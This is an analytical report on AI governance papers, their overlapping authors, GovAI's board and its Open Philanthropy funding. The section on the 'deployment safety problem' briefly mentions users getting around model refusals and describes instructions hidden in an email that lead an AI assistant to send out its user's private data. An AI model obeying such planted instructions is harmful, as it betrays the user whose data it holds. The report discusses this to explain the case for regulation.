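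Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Developers train a foundation model on a broad range of data and can adapt it to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any released model was yet this dangerous, but they wanted rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next one would be. They left out specialised systems, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because narrower laws could deal with those.

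Their argument for regulation starts with three problems. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance usually improves steadily with more data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Some researchers doubted that these jumps were real, and the authors discussed the dispute in an appendix. People can also discover new abilities after a model's release. Users found, for example, that models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do more than it can alone.

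The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot reliably prevent a released model from causing harm. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An outsider could also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its user's private data. Often a skill is harmful only in a context the developer never sees. For example, the same writing ability serves both a company's communications staff and a propagandist.

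The "proliferation problem" is that dangerous abilities can spread quickly. Training the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished model cost far less, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model (the numbers that store what it has learned), and within a week people had posted them online. Thieves could also steal a model, and competitors often match a new one within a year or two. The authors thought that releasing models openly could help research and make companies more accountable, but that developers should hold back potentially dangerous models until they could release them safely.

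If all three problems are real, rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or running power stations, will not be enough, because they would not cover a criminal using a stolen model. The paper concluded that governments would have to oversee how companies develop, release and later improve models, and proposed three building blocks for this oversight.

The paper proposed three measures. The first was a process for writing safety standards, involving ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. The second was to give regulators information through compulsory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a way to make companies comply. Companies could begin by certifying themselves, but the authors did not expect that to be enough. A regulator could publicly name companies that broke the rules, fine them or shut them out of the market.

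Licensing was the strictest option. A developer might need a licence to release a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need one to develop the model, because someone could steal the model before its release or the company could do harm by using it internally. The authors pointed out that the United States already requires special certificates to test experimental aircraft, and makes most people who hold certain dangerous germs register with the government.

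They wrote that licensing would be justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They did not call for immediate licensing, and wrote that applying it to the models of 2023 might burden developers too much.

"Frontier AI Regulation" suggested four initial safety standards. Developers should assess risks thoroughly, including with the kinds of test that Shevlane and colleagues had described. They should let outside experts examine their models, and follow set rules on release that depend on the risk found. After release, they should keep watching for new information, for example by doing a shorter risk assessment every three months.

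The release rules had four levels. A chatbot that could answer only school-level biology questions would need no extra restrictions. If tests found no severe risk but left much uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely, perhaps for a year. An assistant that could help create vaccines but also predict which germs would escape them would need strong safeguards, such as checks on who was using it. If a model could design a germ able to cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture, the developer should not release the model and should consider deleting it.

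Three of the paper's footnotes cite an expert survey of 51 people in support of the proposed practices, with agreement of between 84% and 98%. The figures match those of GovAI's survey. The paper also suggests that future standards could forbid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, but the footnotes do not mention that a similar idea had drawn the most disagreement in the survey. The results were relevant, but they added little independent support because they came from a group that overlapped with the paper's authors.

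Anderljung and colleagues listed many doubts about their own proposals. They could not define frontier AI precisely enough for a law. A simple option was to cover any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but better methods would let developers build equally capable models with fewer. If advanced models became cheap to train, millions of people might be able to make them, and governments would have to focus on defending against misuse. Strict rules could drive companies abroad or slow useful innovation.

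The authors also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that governments could abuse their control over AI. Regulators would depend on experts from the companies they regulated, which might bias the rules in favour of industry. The authors advised governments to consult universities and civil society in detail before carrying out any of the proposals.

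This warning applied to the authors, because the largest group from any one company worked for OpenAI, a likely licence holder. Licensing would have imposed costs and delays on OpenAI, but it could also have kept out smaller competitors, so the authors suggested subsidies to help those competitors comply. The paper does not show which effect mattered more to OpenAI, or whether either mattered to the employees who helped write it.

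### Bodies for governing AI between countries

Ho and colleagues asked which of these tasks countries would need to carry out together. Lewis Ho and Barnhart, both of Google DeepMind, are listed first among the paper's 11 authors. Robert Trager is third and listed GovAI and Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government as his affiliations. The other eight, in alphabetical order, include Dafoe, Brundage of OpenAI and several university scholars. Trager's position suggests he contributed a good deal, but DeepMind led the paper and GovAI, as an organisation, joined it.

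The authors compared four possible bodies:

- A commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would establish what scientists agree on, but political disputes could affect its work.
- An organisation to set safety standards, and perhaps check compliance, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have to keep up with fast-changing technology and persuade countries to join.
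- A partnership to spread access to advanced AI could help poorer countries, but might also spread dangerous abilities.
- A joint safety research project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, might struggle to get access to the most advanced models and could draw safety researchers away from frontier labs.

### Computing power as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had three corresponding authors, Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of GovAI and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge. Eight of its 19 authors are listed as primary authors, including three from OpenAI and three from GovAI. None of the 19 was from Google DeepMind. The names appear roughly in order of contribution, with Sastry first and Heim second.

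The paper does not record who brought this group together. In its annual report for 2024, GovAI says only that its researchers "contributed to" the publication. "Brokered" fits best, because people from a company, a think tank and a university shared the main work, but OpenAI or Cambridge could equally have been the broker instead of GovAI.

Sastry and colleagues agreed with *Frontier AI Regulation* that rules about releasing models would not be enough, and looked for a practical way to oversee development. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") to build AI systems. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, but compute comes from AI chips, which are physical objects.

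"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern. Compute is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. Its supply chain is also concentrated, because TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

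Governments could use these properties to learn who is training powerful models, to direct computing power towards beneficial projects, and to enforce rules. They could, for example, require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or limit how many chips a buyer can link together.

The more far-reaching ideas included chips that would stop working when a digital licence expired, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run before it could start. The authors compared this requirement to the locks on nuclear weapons. They presented these ideas as possibilities to study and disagreed widely about which, if any, were desirable.

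*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* devoted a chapter to risks and safeguards. Monitoring computers could expose personal information and trade secrets, and hackers could attack a system that lets regulators switch off chips remotely. Control over computing power could also help governments suppress dissent or help corporations use the state for their own ends. Anyone with a veto over training runs could gain enormous power over technical progress. The paper cited the critics Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on the dangers of central control. Howard had also taken part in GovAI's discussion of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

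To reduce these dangers, the paper recommended exempting consumer devices and small projects, collecting as little private information as possible, reviewing the rules at least once a year, and giving people ways to challenge them, such as judicial review. It also recommended controlling compute only to prevent harms so large that punishing someone afterwards would be inadequate.

Chips for AI data centres made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules limited to them could leave nearly all computing unaffected. The paper estimates that 10^26 operations from a cloud company would cost at least $100 million. However, its footnote calculates that figure for GPT-4, which it estimates needed only a fifth as many operations. The same assumptions give about $500 million for 10^26 operations. Either sum is far more than an individual or a university laboratory could afford.

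Controls on computing power have limits even with good safeguards. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, and some specialised models already need little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A small biological model could be dangerous without attracting a regulator's attention. Controls on chips might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability without preventing it, and the paper proposes that society use that time to prepare defences.

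## Shared authors, job moves and board seats

Many people co-wrote several of the papers, and some changed employers between papers. Together, the papers show which people and institutions were in regular contact. These ties are much stronger evidence of access than of control. GovAI and OpenAI could have the same ties whether GovAI influenced OpenAI, OpenAI influenced GovAI, or neither influenced the other.

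### Who signed more than one paper

The count here covers five of the cross-sector papers:

- the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, by Brundage and colleagues
- the 2020 report on trustworthy AI, also by Brundage and colleagues
- the 2023 paper on model evaluation, by Shevlane and colleagues
- the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation, by Anderljung and colleagues
- the 2024 paper on computing power, by Sastry and colleagues

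The five papers have 149 author credits, which belong to 109 people. Of these people, 83 signed one paper and 26 signed at least two. Those 26 hold 66 of the credits, or 44%. The overlap remains without the 2020 paper, which has a very long author list. Of the 69 people who signed the other four papers, 17 signed more than one of them.

Ten people signed three or more. The table gives the main affiliations that each person listed at the time.

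| Author | Malicious use, 2018 | Trustworthy AI, 2020 | Model evaluation, 2023 | Frontier regulation, 2023 | Computing power, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Cambridge | Cambridge | Cambridge | Cambridge | Cambridge |
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI | – | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Markus Anderljung | – | FHI | GovAI | GovAI | GovAI |
| Haydn Belfield | Cambridge | Cambridge | – | – | Cambridge |
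| Yoshua Bengio | – | Montreal | Montreal | – | Montreal |
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | – | – |
| Allan Dafoe | FHI, Yale | FHI | Google DeepMind | – | – |
| Gillian Hadfield | – | OpenAI, Toronto | – | OpenAI, Toronto | Toronto |
| Jade Leung | – | FHI | OpenAI | OpenAI | – |
| Cullen O'Keefe | – | OpenAI | – | OpenAI | OpenAI, Institute for Law & AI |

Another 16 people co-wrote two papers each: Emma Bluemke, Peter Eckersley, Sebastian Farquhar, Carrick Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Lewis Ho, Sara Hooker, Noam Kolt, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Girish Sastry, Paul Scharre, Divya Siddarth, Helen Toner, Robert Trager, Adrian Weller and Jess Whittlestone.

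Avin is the only person on all five papers, and he worked at Cambridge throughout, which suggests that Oxford was not the only centre of this work. Three institutions appear on every paper. People who listed OpenAI fill 24 of the 149 author places, people at FHI or GovAI fill 22, and people at Cambridge fill 16. Google DeepMind has 12 places, but ten of them are on the model evaluation paper.

However, being listed as an author can mean very different amounts of work. Avin was the second author in 2018 and one of five joint leaders in 2020, but by 2024 he was 16th of 19 in a list that runs roughly in order of contribution. Anderljung moved in the opposite direction, from last of 59 in 2020 to main contributor in 2023 and fourth in 2024. Cambridge still had a leading part in 2024 through Belfield, who was a corresponding author in both 2020 and 2024. But each of the two 2023 papers had only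 one Cambridge author, and Avin led neither.

Each person's total also depends on which papers are counted. If the count included the 2023 paper on international institutions, Brundage would have five papers as an author too.

### Former colleagues on the regulation paper

Title pages give an author's employer at the time of publication, so they can leave out earlier connections. GovAI named its staff, advisory board and affiliates in a post from about early 2022 announcing its relaunch as a non-profit. Several connections between that list and the July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation are missing from the paper's title page.

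Four of the 24 authors gave GovAI as an affiliation in 2023: Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Trager. The post lists all four, Schuett as an affiliate and the others as staff. It also lists five of the paper's other authors. Joslyn Barnhart, who worked at Google DeepMind by 2023, was GovAI's applied research lead. The other four were affiliates: Brundage, Leung and O'Keefe, who were all at OpenAI in 2023, and Tantum Collins, who listed Harvard on the paper.

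Nine of the 24 authors appear in the post, including five of the six main contributors. The sixth, Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, does not. The post includes four of the six authors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Hadfield or Ho.

"Affiliate" was a loose term. The post describes a "broader affiliate community" but sets out no duties for its members. O'Keefe, who already worked at OpenAI in 2020, may never have been on the Oxford group's payroll. But Brundage and Leung had both worked at FHI, and Barnhart had been on GovAI's staff, so the cooperation between GovAI and the labs on this paper was partly between former colleagues.

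This was more pronounced on the regulation paper than on the others. The table applies the same list of names to all five.

| Paper | Authors named in GovAI's 2022 post | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, 2018 | 5 of 26 | 19% |
| Trustworthy AI, 2020 | 9 of 59 | 15% |
| Model evaluation, 2023 | 5 of 21 | 24% |
| Frontier regulation, 2023 | 9 of 24 | 38% |
| Computing power, 2024 | 4 of 19 | 21% |

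A list from 2022 is an imperfect guide to GovAI's circle in other years. It omits Lennart Heim, for example, who was at GovAI when he helped lead the paper on computing power. Still, the regulation paper stands out, and it was also the one that discussed licensing AI companies. The employers on its title page alone would have made its main contributors seem more independent of one another than they were.

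The overlap has an innocent explanation, since few people worked on the subject and organisers tend to invite people they know and trust. Fifteen of the 24 authors are not in the 2022 post, among them people at Microsoft, several universities and a law firm. The wider group of repeat authors did not depend on GovAI's circle either. Without the people in the 2022 post, every pair of the five papers still shares at least one author. Without Avin as well, only the 2018 report and the regulation paper have no author in common. This does not mean that the papers would have existed without GovAI.

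People who write about AI policy often have industry ties, which their papers do not always disclose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others because five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of other AI companies. The papers from GovAI's circle listed their authors' company jobs but, like most papers, left out former jobs and unpaid affiliations.

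### What kind of broker

The sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez proposed in 1989 that brokers differ according to the groups they connect. They sort people into groups, then look for chains of three people in which the middle person links the other two. *A Weighted and Normalized Gould-Fernandez brokerage measure* (2021) sets out the five resulting roles. The fourth role in the table has several names, including "consultant", which is used in *Information seeking for making evidence-informed decisions*, a study of a Canadian public health department.

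| Role | What the broker does | A possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Connects two members of the broker's own group | Garfinkel, between researchers at GovAI |
| Gatekeeper | Lets an outsider into the broker's own group | Dafoe at DeepMind, if he brought GovAI's researchers into the model evaluation paper |
| Representative | Puts the broker's own group in touch with an outsider | Avin in 2018, between Cambridge colleagues and OpenAI |
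| Consultant | Connects two members of a group to which the broker does not belong | Anderljung, between employees of two frontier labs |
| Liaison | Connects two different groups and belongs to neither | Dafoe in 2020, between DeepMind and scholars of relations between states |

These cases are judgements based on jobs and events, because the papers rarely record who introduced whom. Coauthorship data cannot show this either. Two people who sign the same paper are linked directly in the data, even if a third person introduced them a month earlier. The links also have no direction, so the data cannot distinguish a gatekeeper from a representative.

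A harder problem is that Gould and Fernandez's method puts each person in only one group. Korinek listed three affiliations on the regulation paper, and Hadfield was at OpenAI and the University of Toronto at the same time. Former jobs also make it harder to assign people to groups. If Anderljung had introduced Barnhart of DeepMind to Leung of OpenAI, his role would depend on how the groups were defined. He would be a liaison between two companies if each employer were a separate group, but a consultant to the frontier labs if they formed one group. All three names are in GovAI's post of 2022, so if that list defined the group, he would be a coordinator introducing one member of GovAI's circle to another.

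Whether influence looks outsized depends partly on how the contributors are grouped. The main contributors to the regulation paper came from two frontier labs, GovAI, a university, and think tanks in two countries, but five of the six already belonged to one community, according to the 2022 list. Their employers matter more for judging whose commercial interests were represented, while their shared background is more relevant to whether they were likely to start from similar assumptions.

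### How unusual these networks are

Papers with both company and university authors are fairly uncommon in AI research. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares how often the two groups publish together with how often they would if authors teamed up at random. In all three computer science subfields it covers, the median ratio was well below one, meaning that the groups mixed much less than chance predicts. Random mixing is a demanding standard, since most people write with colleagues in their own building. Some papers with authors of unknown affiliation were also collaborations, so a count that misses them makes the gap look larger than it is. Even so, bringing lab employees and academics together on several papers took some effort.

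*What holds AI safety together*, a study of about 200 AI safety papers, suggests that people with more than one affiliation usually make such connections. Coauthorship linked more than 95% of the papers' authors in a single network. The study scored each author by how often they lay on the shortest chain of coauthors between two other people. Authors who listed more than one affiliation across the papers were under 10% of the total, but over 60% of those with scores above the 75th percentile. Both figures can be right only if a large share of authors tied on the lowest score, which is likely because someone with a single paper connects nobody. Most of these well-connected people had changed jobs in mid-career. Brundage, Dafoe and Leung fit this description closely, which suggests that their position was normal for people who move between sectors.

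Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write together, which is one sign of whether the safety community is cut off from other experts. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep powerful systems under control, while ethics researchers concentrate on unfairness, accountability and harm to people now. The study collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics, written by 20,690 people. Its network of authors includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

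Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, safety or ethics. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five coauthorship steps. When they assigned the labels to the same authors at random, the figure was 21.5%, so the separation is real but modest by this measure. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields, which does not suggest two isolated communities.

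Roytburg and Miller also found that the 1% of authors with the most connections lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields, and they conclude that contact depends on a small number of brokers. When the labels were assigned at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many coauthors, and would exist without any division between safety and ethics. GovAI's circle is also concentrated, with a quarter of the authors filling nearly half the places. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports, the form in which the five policy papers came out, so their results can be compared with GovAI's network but do not measure it.

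Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, partly from the websites of 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model then scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. On these scores, 95.4% of the papers fell into the "disengagement" category. Of the other 163 papers with a score, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two and 32 attacked the other field.

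Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But they give their lowest score to any paper that never mentions the other field, and a technical paper on a narrow problem may have no reason to mention it. The 95.4% figure is therefore better evidence that papers leave out the other field than that researchers refuse to discuss it. The omission still matters for policy, because officials who consult only one of these literatures will learn little about the other. Neither study shows that GovAI or anyone else kept ethics researchers out of a particular paper.

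### Moves into companies and governments

Four of the 26 repeat authors moved from FHI to a frontier lab between papers. Brundage and Leung went to OpenAI, and Dafoe and Farquhar went to DeepMind. None of the 26 moved from a frontier lab to GovAI. Barnhart and Toby Shevlane, who had ties to GovAI and each signed one of the five papers, also moved to DeepMind. GovAI announced in its relaunch post that Shevlane would soon join as a research fellow, and by May 2023 he was at DeepMind.

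These moves gave the labs employees who already knew GovAI's researchers and ideas, and gave GovAI contacts inside the labs. Someone who joins a company may persuade it to take outside proposals seriously, or come to see regulation from the company's point of view. The published papers are consistent with both, so it is hard to judge which side gained more influence.

Leung's career spanned the most sectors. In 2020 she was at FHI, a research institute that proposed rules for AI companies, and in 2023 she was at OpenAI. By November 2025, when she spoke at a GovAI event in London, she was the British Prime Minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI companies' models. Officials with this range of experience are useful to a government short of technical knowledge, but they also make it more likely that officials, companies and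 outside advisers will share assumptions.

Anderljung was seconded to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the British Prime Minister, and later helped to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to GovAI, Garfinkel and another of its researchers, Sam Manning, helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that Bengio chaired. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists Claire Dennis and Ben Clifford as members of its secretariat at the British institute. Dennis and Clifford also wrote an analysis of the 2025 Paris summit on AI with Garfinkel, Anderljung and Trager. GovAI was one of 19 civil society organisations that reviewed the safety report, alongside the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mozilla and the Royal Society.

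GovAI's training programmes now produce many more such connections than its senior staff could. GovAI says that fellows from 2024 went to the British technology ministry, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. For 2025 it adds Anthropic, the US Senate, the AI Security Institute and several think tanks. Its research scholars, who stay for a year, have gone to DeepMind, Microsoft and the EU AI Office. GovAI does not say how many went to each place, so these lists do not show whether most alumni work for governments, companies or non-profits.

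In GovAI's first full survey of former fellows, the average respondent estimated that the programme had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. These estimates are guesses about what would have happened without the programme. GovAI accepted fewer than one in 200 applicants in 2024, and people that strong might have found similar jobs anyway. GovAI also concluded from the survey that expanding fellows' professional networks had contributed a lot to their later careers, which is more direct evidence that it connects people. However, the large groups of fellows came after most of the cross-sector papers, so they cannot explain how those papers came about.

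Researchers who leave GovAI sometimes organise similar projects elsewhere. Trager was at GovAI in 2023 and at an Oxford AI governance institute by early 2024. Velasco and Trager led the group that wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), which lists 18 affiliations, including GovAI, Cambridge, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. No Chinese institution appears on the title pages of the five earlier papers. Researchers have continued to write together across sectors since GovAI stopped being central to this work, and they now come from a wider range of countries.

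### Who sat on GovAI's board

The relaunch post named five members of the advisory board: Ajeya Cotra, Dafoe, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Toner. Dafoe worked for DeepMind and Cotra for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's funder. McCauley and Toner sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. Ord was a philosopher at Oxford. The post mentions Dafoe's job at DeepMind but not the other members' positions.

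GovAI had said it wanted no single sector to have a majority on its advisory board. No sector had one by main occupation, since Toner worked at a Georgetown University think tank and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. But three of the five members had a formal role at a frontier lab or its parent, and a fourth worked for a major funder. The board could not give GovAI's director binding orders, but its members could offer advice, introductions and early warning of the labs' plans.

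As board members, McCauley and Toner, two of GovAI's advisers, had formal authority over OpenAI for most of the period in which GovAI and OpenAI employees were writing about regulation together. The papers contain no evidence that they used this authority to influence the text. In November 2023 they voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and both women left the board.

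When the advisory board became a board of directors in 2024, Dafoe and Cotra left. The board considered dozens of candidates and invited Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI:FAR research programme at Cambridge. They joined McCauley, Ord and Toner. GovAI's annual report for 2025 lists the same five directors. GovAI's British subsidiary has a separate board of Ord, Anderljung and the operations manager, Paul Harding.

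According to the jobs listed in the annual report, none of the five directors has a post at a frontier lab or at GovAI's largest known funder. This removed the most obvious conflicts of interest from the board just as it gained legal power. However, both new members already belonged to the same professional network. Ding was a GovAI affiliate in 2022, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 reports.

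## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy has given GovAI more money than any other donor whose grants are public. Between July 2017 and June 2025 it recommended at least $16.5 million for GovAI and for Dafoe's earlier research at Yale and Oxford. Dafoe's team also received an undisclosed share of larger grants to FHI.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna do much of their giving, publish short pages about their grants. Each page gives the recipient, the amount and a sentence or two on the purpose. The pages do not include applications or name rejected applicants. Recipients sometimes check the wording, and GovAI's staff reviewed the page on the 2020 grant before Open Philanthropy published it.

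### Grants to GovAI and its predecessors

The table combines Open Philanthropy's list of its GovAI grants with pages on individual grants, including Good Ventures' *Yale University* and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017).

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | FHI | $1,995,425 | General support, partly for the Governance of AI Program |
| July 2017 | Yale | $299,320 | Two gifts for Dafoe's research |
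| 2018 | Oxford | $429,770 | Dafoe's research at FHI |
| July 2018 | FHI | $12,250,810 | Three years, many projects; amount revised five times |
| May 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Three visiting researchers |
| December 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 | Two years |
| September 2022 | GovAI | $50,532 | Workshop on computing power |
| 2022 or 2023 | GovAI | $19,200 | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | GovAI | $3,000,000 | General support; amount revised at least twice |
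| October 2024 | GovAI | $2,500,000 | General support |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $400,000 | General support over two years |
| November 2024 | GovAI | $600,000 | General support |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $2,995,207 | Two grants for general support |
| February 2025 | GovAI | $441,613 | Building the field of AI governance |
| May 2025 | GovAI | not counted | The page on the June grant mentions it |
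| June 2025 | GovAI | $2,800,000 | General support |

The Yale gifts paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. They also covered salary, relocation and health insurance costs for Dafoe's work in Oxford, so Open Philanthropy helped pay for the move that led to GovAI.

The July 2018 award to FHI is by far the largest in the table, but most of it probably went to other teams. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, the award could rise to £13.4 million over three years if FHI hired enough people. It covered AI, biosecurity and research on humanity's long-term prospects, and the largest parts were for a training programme and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance.

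Nobody has published the split. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a late 2020 post by Open Philanthropy staff member Luke Muehlhauser, puts the AI governance share of this award below 35%, or less than $4.3 million, though he calls his percentages "just guesses". Open Philanthropy's eight listed grants to FHI total $20.4 million, but not all of that should be counted as support for GovAI.

The published amount of the May 2023 grant also changed, from $1.5 million in Open Philanthropy's March 2024 revision to $3 million in Good Ventures' July 2024 revision. GovAI may therefore have had much less than $3 million from this grant when *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July 2023. It could also still draw on the December 2021 grant, which was for research and for training newcomers to the field, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

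GovAI was not yet a separate legal entity, so some of the money went through other charities. The 2020 grant went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that helps university research groups, and the 2021 grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

The table has no grants from 2026, but this doesn't mean the funding stopped. After a call for proposals closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving wrote that it expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year.

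### How much of GovAI's budget this covers

GovAI's annual reports name its main donors but not how much each gave, so Open Philanthropy's share can only be estimated by comparing its awards with GovAI's spending. GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy awarded it $2.5 million that October and $1 million in November, a total equal to 58% of the year's spending. Open Philanthropy also increased its May 2023 grant by $1.5 million between March and July 2024. With that increase included, the total is $5 million, or 82%.

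Neither percentage is a true share of income. GovAI probably spent much of the autumn money in 2025, and Open Philanthropy meant $400,000 of it to last two years. The July revision may also have recorded money that GovAI had already received.

In 2025, the February and June grants totaled $6.24 million, or 52% of the $11.9 million that GovAI spent that year. The true share could be higher, because this total leaves out the May grant that Good Ventures' *GovAI* mentions, or lower, because some of the June money may have been for 2026. Over 2024 and 2025 together, awards equal 54% of spending, or 63% with the July 2024 increase included. Open Philanthropy most likely paid for more than half of GovAI's work in these two years, and perhaps as much as four-fifths in 2024.

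Open Philanthropy's share was probably at least as high earlier. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, GovAI had received almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 80% of this total, which omits at least one other donor.

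GovAI acknowledged in its report for 2024 that it relied on a "relatively small number of donors". It planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find more.

### The other donors

GovAI's other institutional donors mostly belong to the same philanthropic community as Open Philanthropy, and money moves between some of them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy also supported. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Funds grant report *July 2021*. By 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was naming Tallinn and Moskovitz as joint sources of some grants.

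The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave Dafoe an early grant. Its *Governance of AI Programme* records $276,000 for research on the institutions that advanced AI might require. Open Philanthropy made four grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2015 and 2018. When GovAI relaunched, it also named the "Center for Emerging Risk Research" as a funder, apparently meaning the Center on Emerging Risk Research, the Swiss non-profit that backed the Cooperative AI Foundation.

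Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, gave to GovAI in both 2024 and 2025. GovAI does not publish the amounts or say whose money it was, so it is unclear how far Longview widened the donor base. The Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors made large gifts in 2024. In 2025 GovAI thanked the many people who gave through two donation websites.

Donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round disagreed about GovAI, even though they knew one another. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. Six worked on the main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The process also produced a recommendation based on the average of all twelve sets of estimates.

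The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives these results for GovAI:

| Source of the recommendation | Amount for GovAI |
|---|---|
| Main track | $0 |
| Fairness track | $318,000 |
| Freedom track | $7,000 |
| Average of all evaluators | $431,000 |
| Total | $756,000 |

The fairness track recommended $318,000 for GovAI, the most it recommended for any organisation on the published list. Two of the track's three evaluators, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, wrote the 2026 study of how rarely AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other, so GovAI had support from people who knew the ethics literature well.

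Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had recently joined GovAI's board, was one of the main-track evaluators. His track recommended nothing for GovAI, but his estimates were part of the average, so he may have slightly raised or lowered the result. The fund did not explain in the announcement how it dealt with such conflicts.

GovAI had already been awarded $60,000 of the $756,000, but the other $696,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if other people also gave. The fund introduced these pledges partly to make organisations less dependent on a few donors.

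### The funder's other grants

Open Philanthropy also supported many of the institutions that worked with GovAI. Muehlhauser's post lists 37 grants, made between 2015 and 2020, that Open Philanthropy hoped would help AI governance in some way. The table shows recipients connected to the cross-sector papers.

| Recipient | Years of grants | Connection to the papers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | Employer of authors on all five |
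| Electronic Frontier Foundation | 2016 | The digital rights group on the 2018 report |
| Center for a New American Security | 2017, 2018, 2020 | Employer of Paul Scharre, who signed two |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 2019 | Later employer of Helen Toner, who signed two |

When the report on malicious uses came out in February 2018, Open Philanthropy had already funded FHI, Yale, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security. The title page listed all five as authors' employers. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grants to the Center for a New American Security were specifically for Scharre's work.

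The OpenAI grant is a reason not to treat GovAI and OpenAI as completely separate when asking who paid for the papers. However, Muehlhauser estimated that 35% to 90% of its value was for AI governance, with the rest for other work, including technical safety research. The grant was also made in 2017, so it is weak evidence of who paid OpenAI's policy staff in 2023, when the company had much more money from other sources.

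Cambridge is the main exception. None of the 37 grants went to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk or the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, although people from Cambridge co-led the 2018 and 2020 reports. The list covers only grants related to AI governance and stops in 2020, so it does not rule out other support. Still, it is evidence that Cambridge, one of the most active organisers, did not depend on Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme the way GovAI did.

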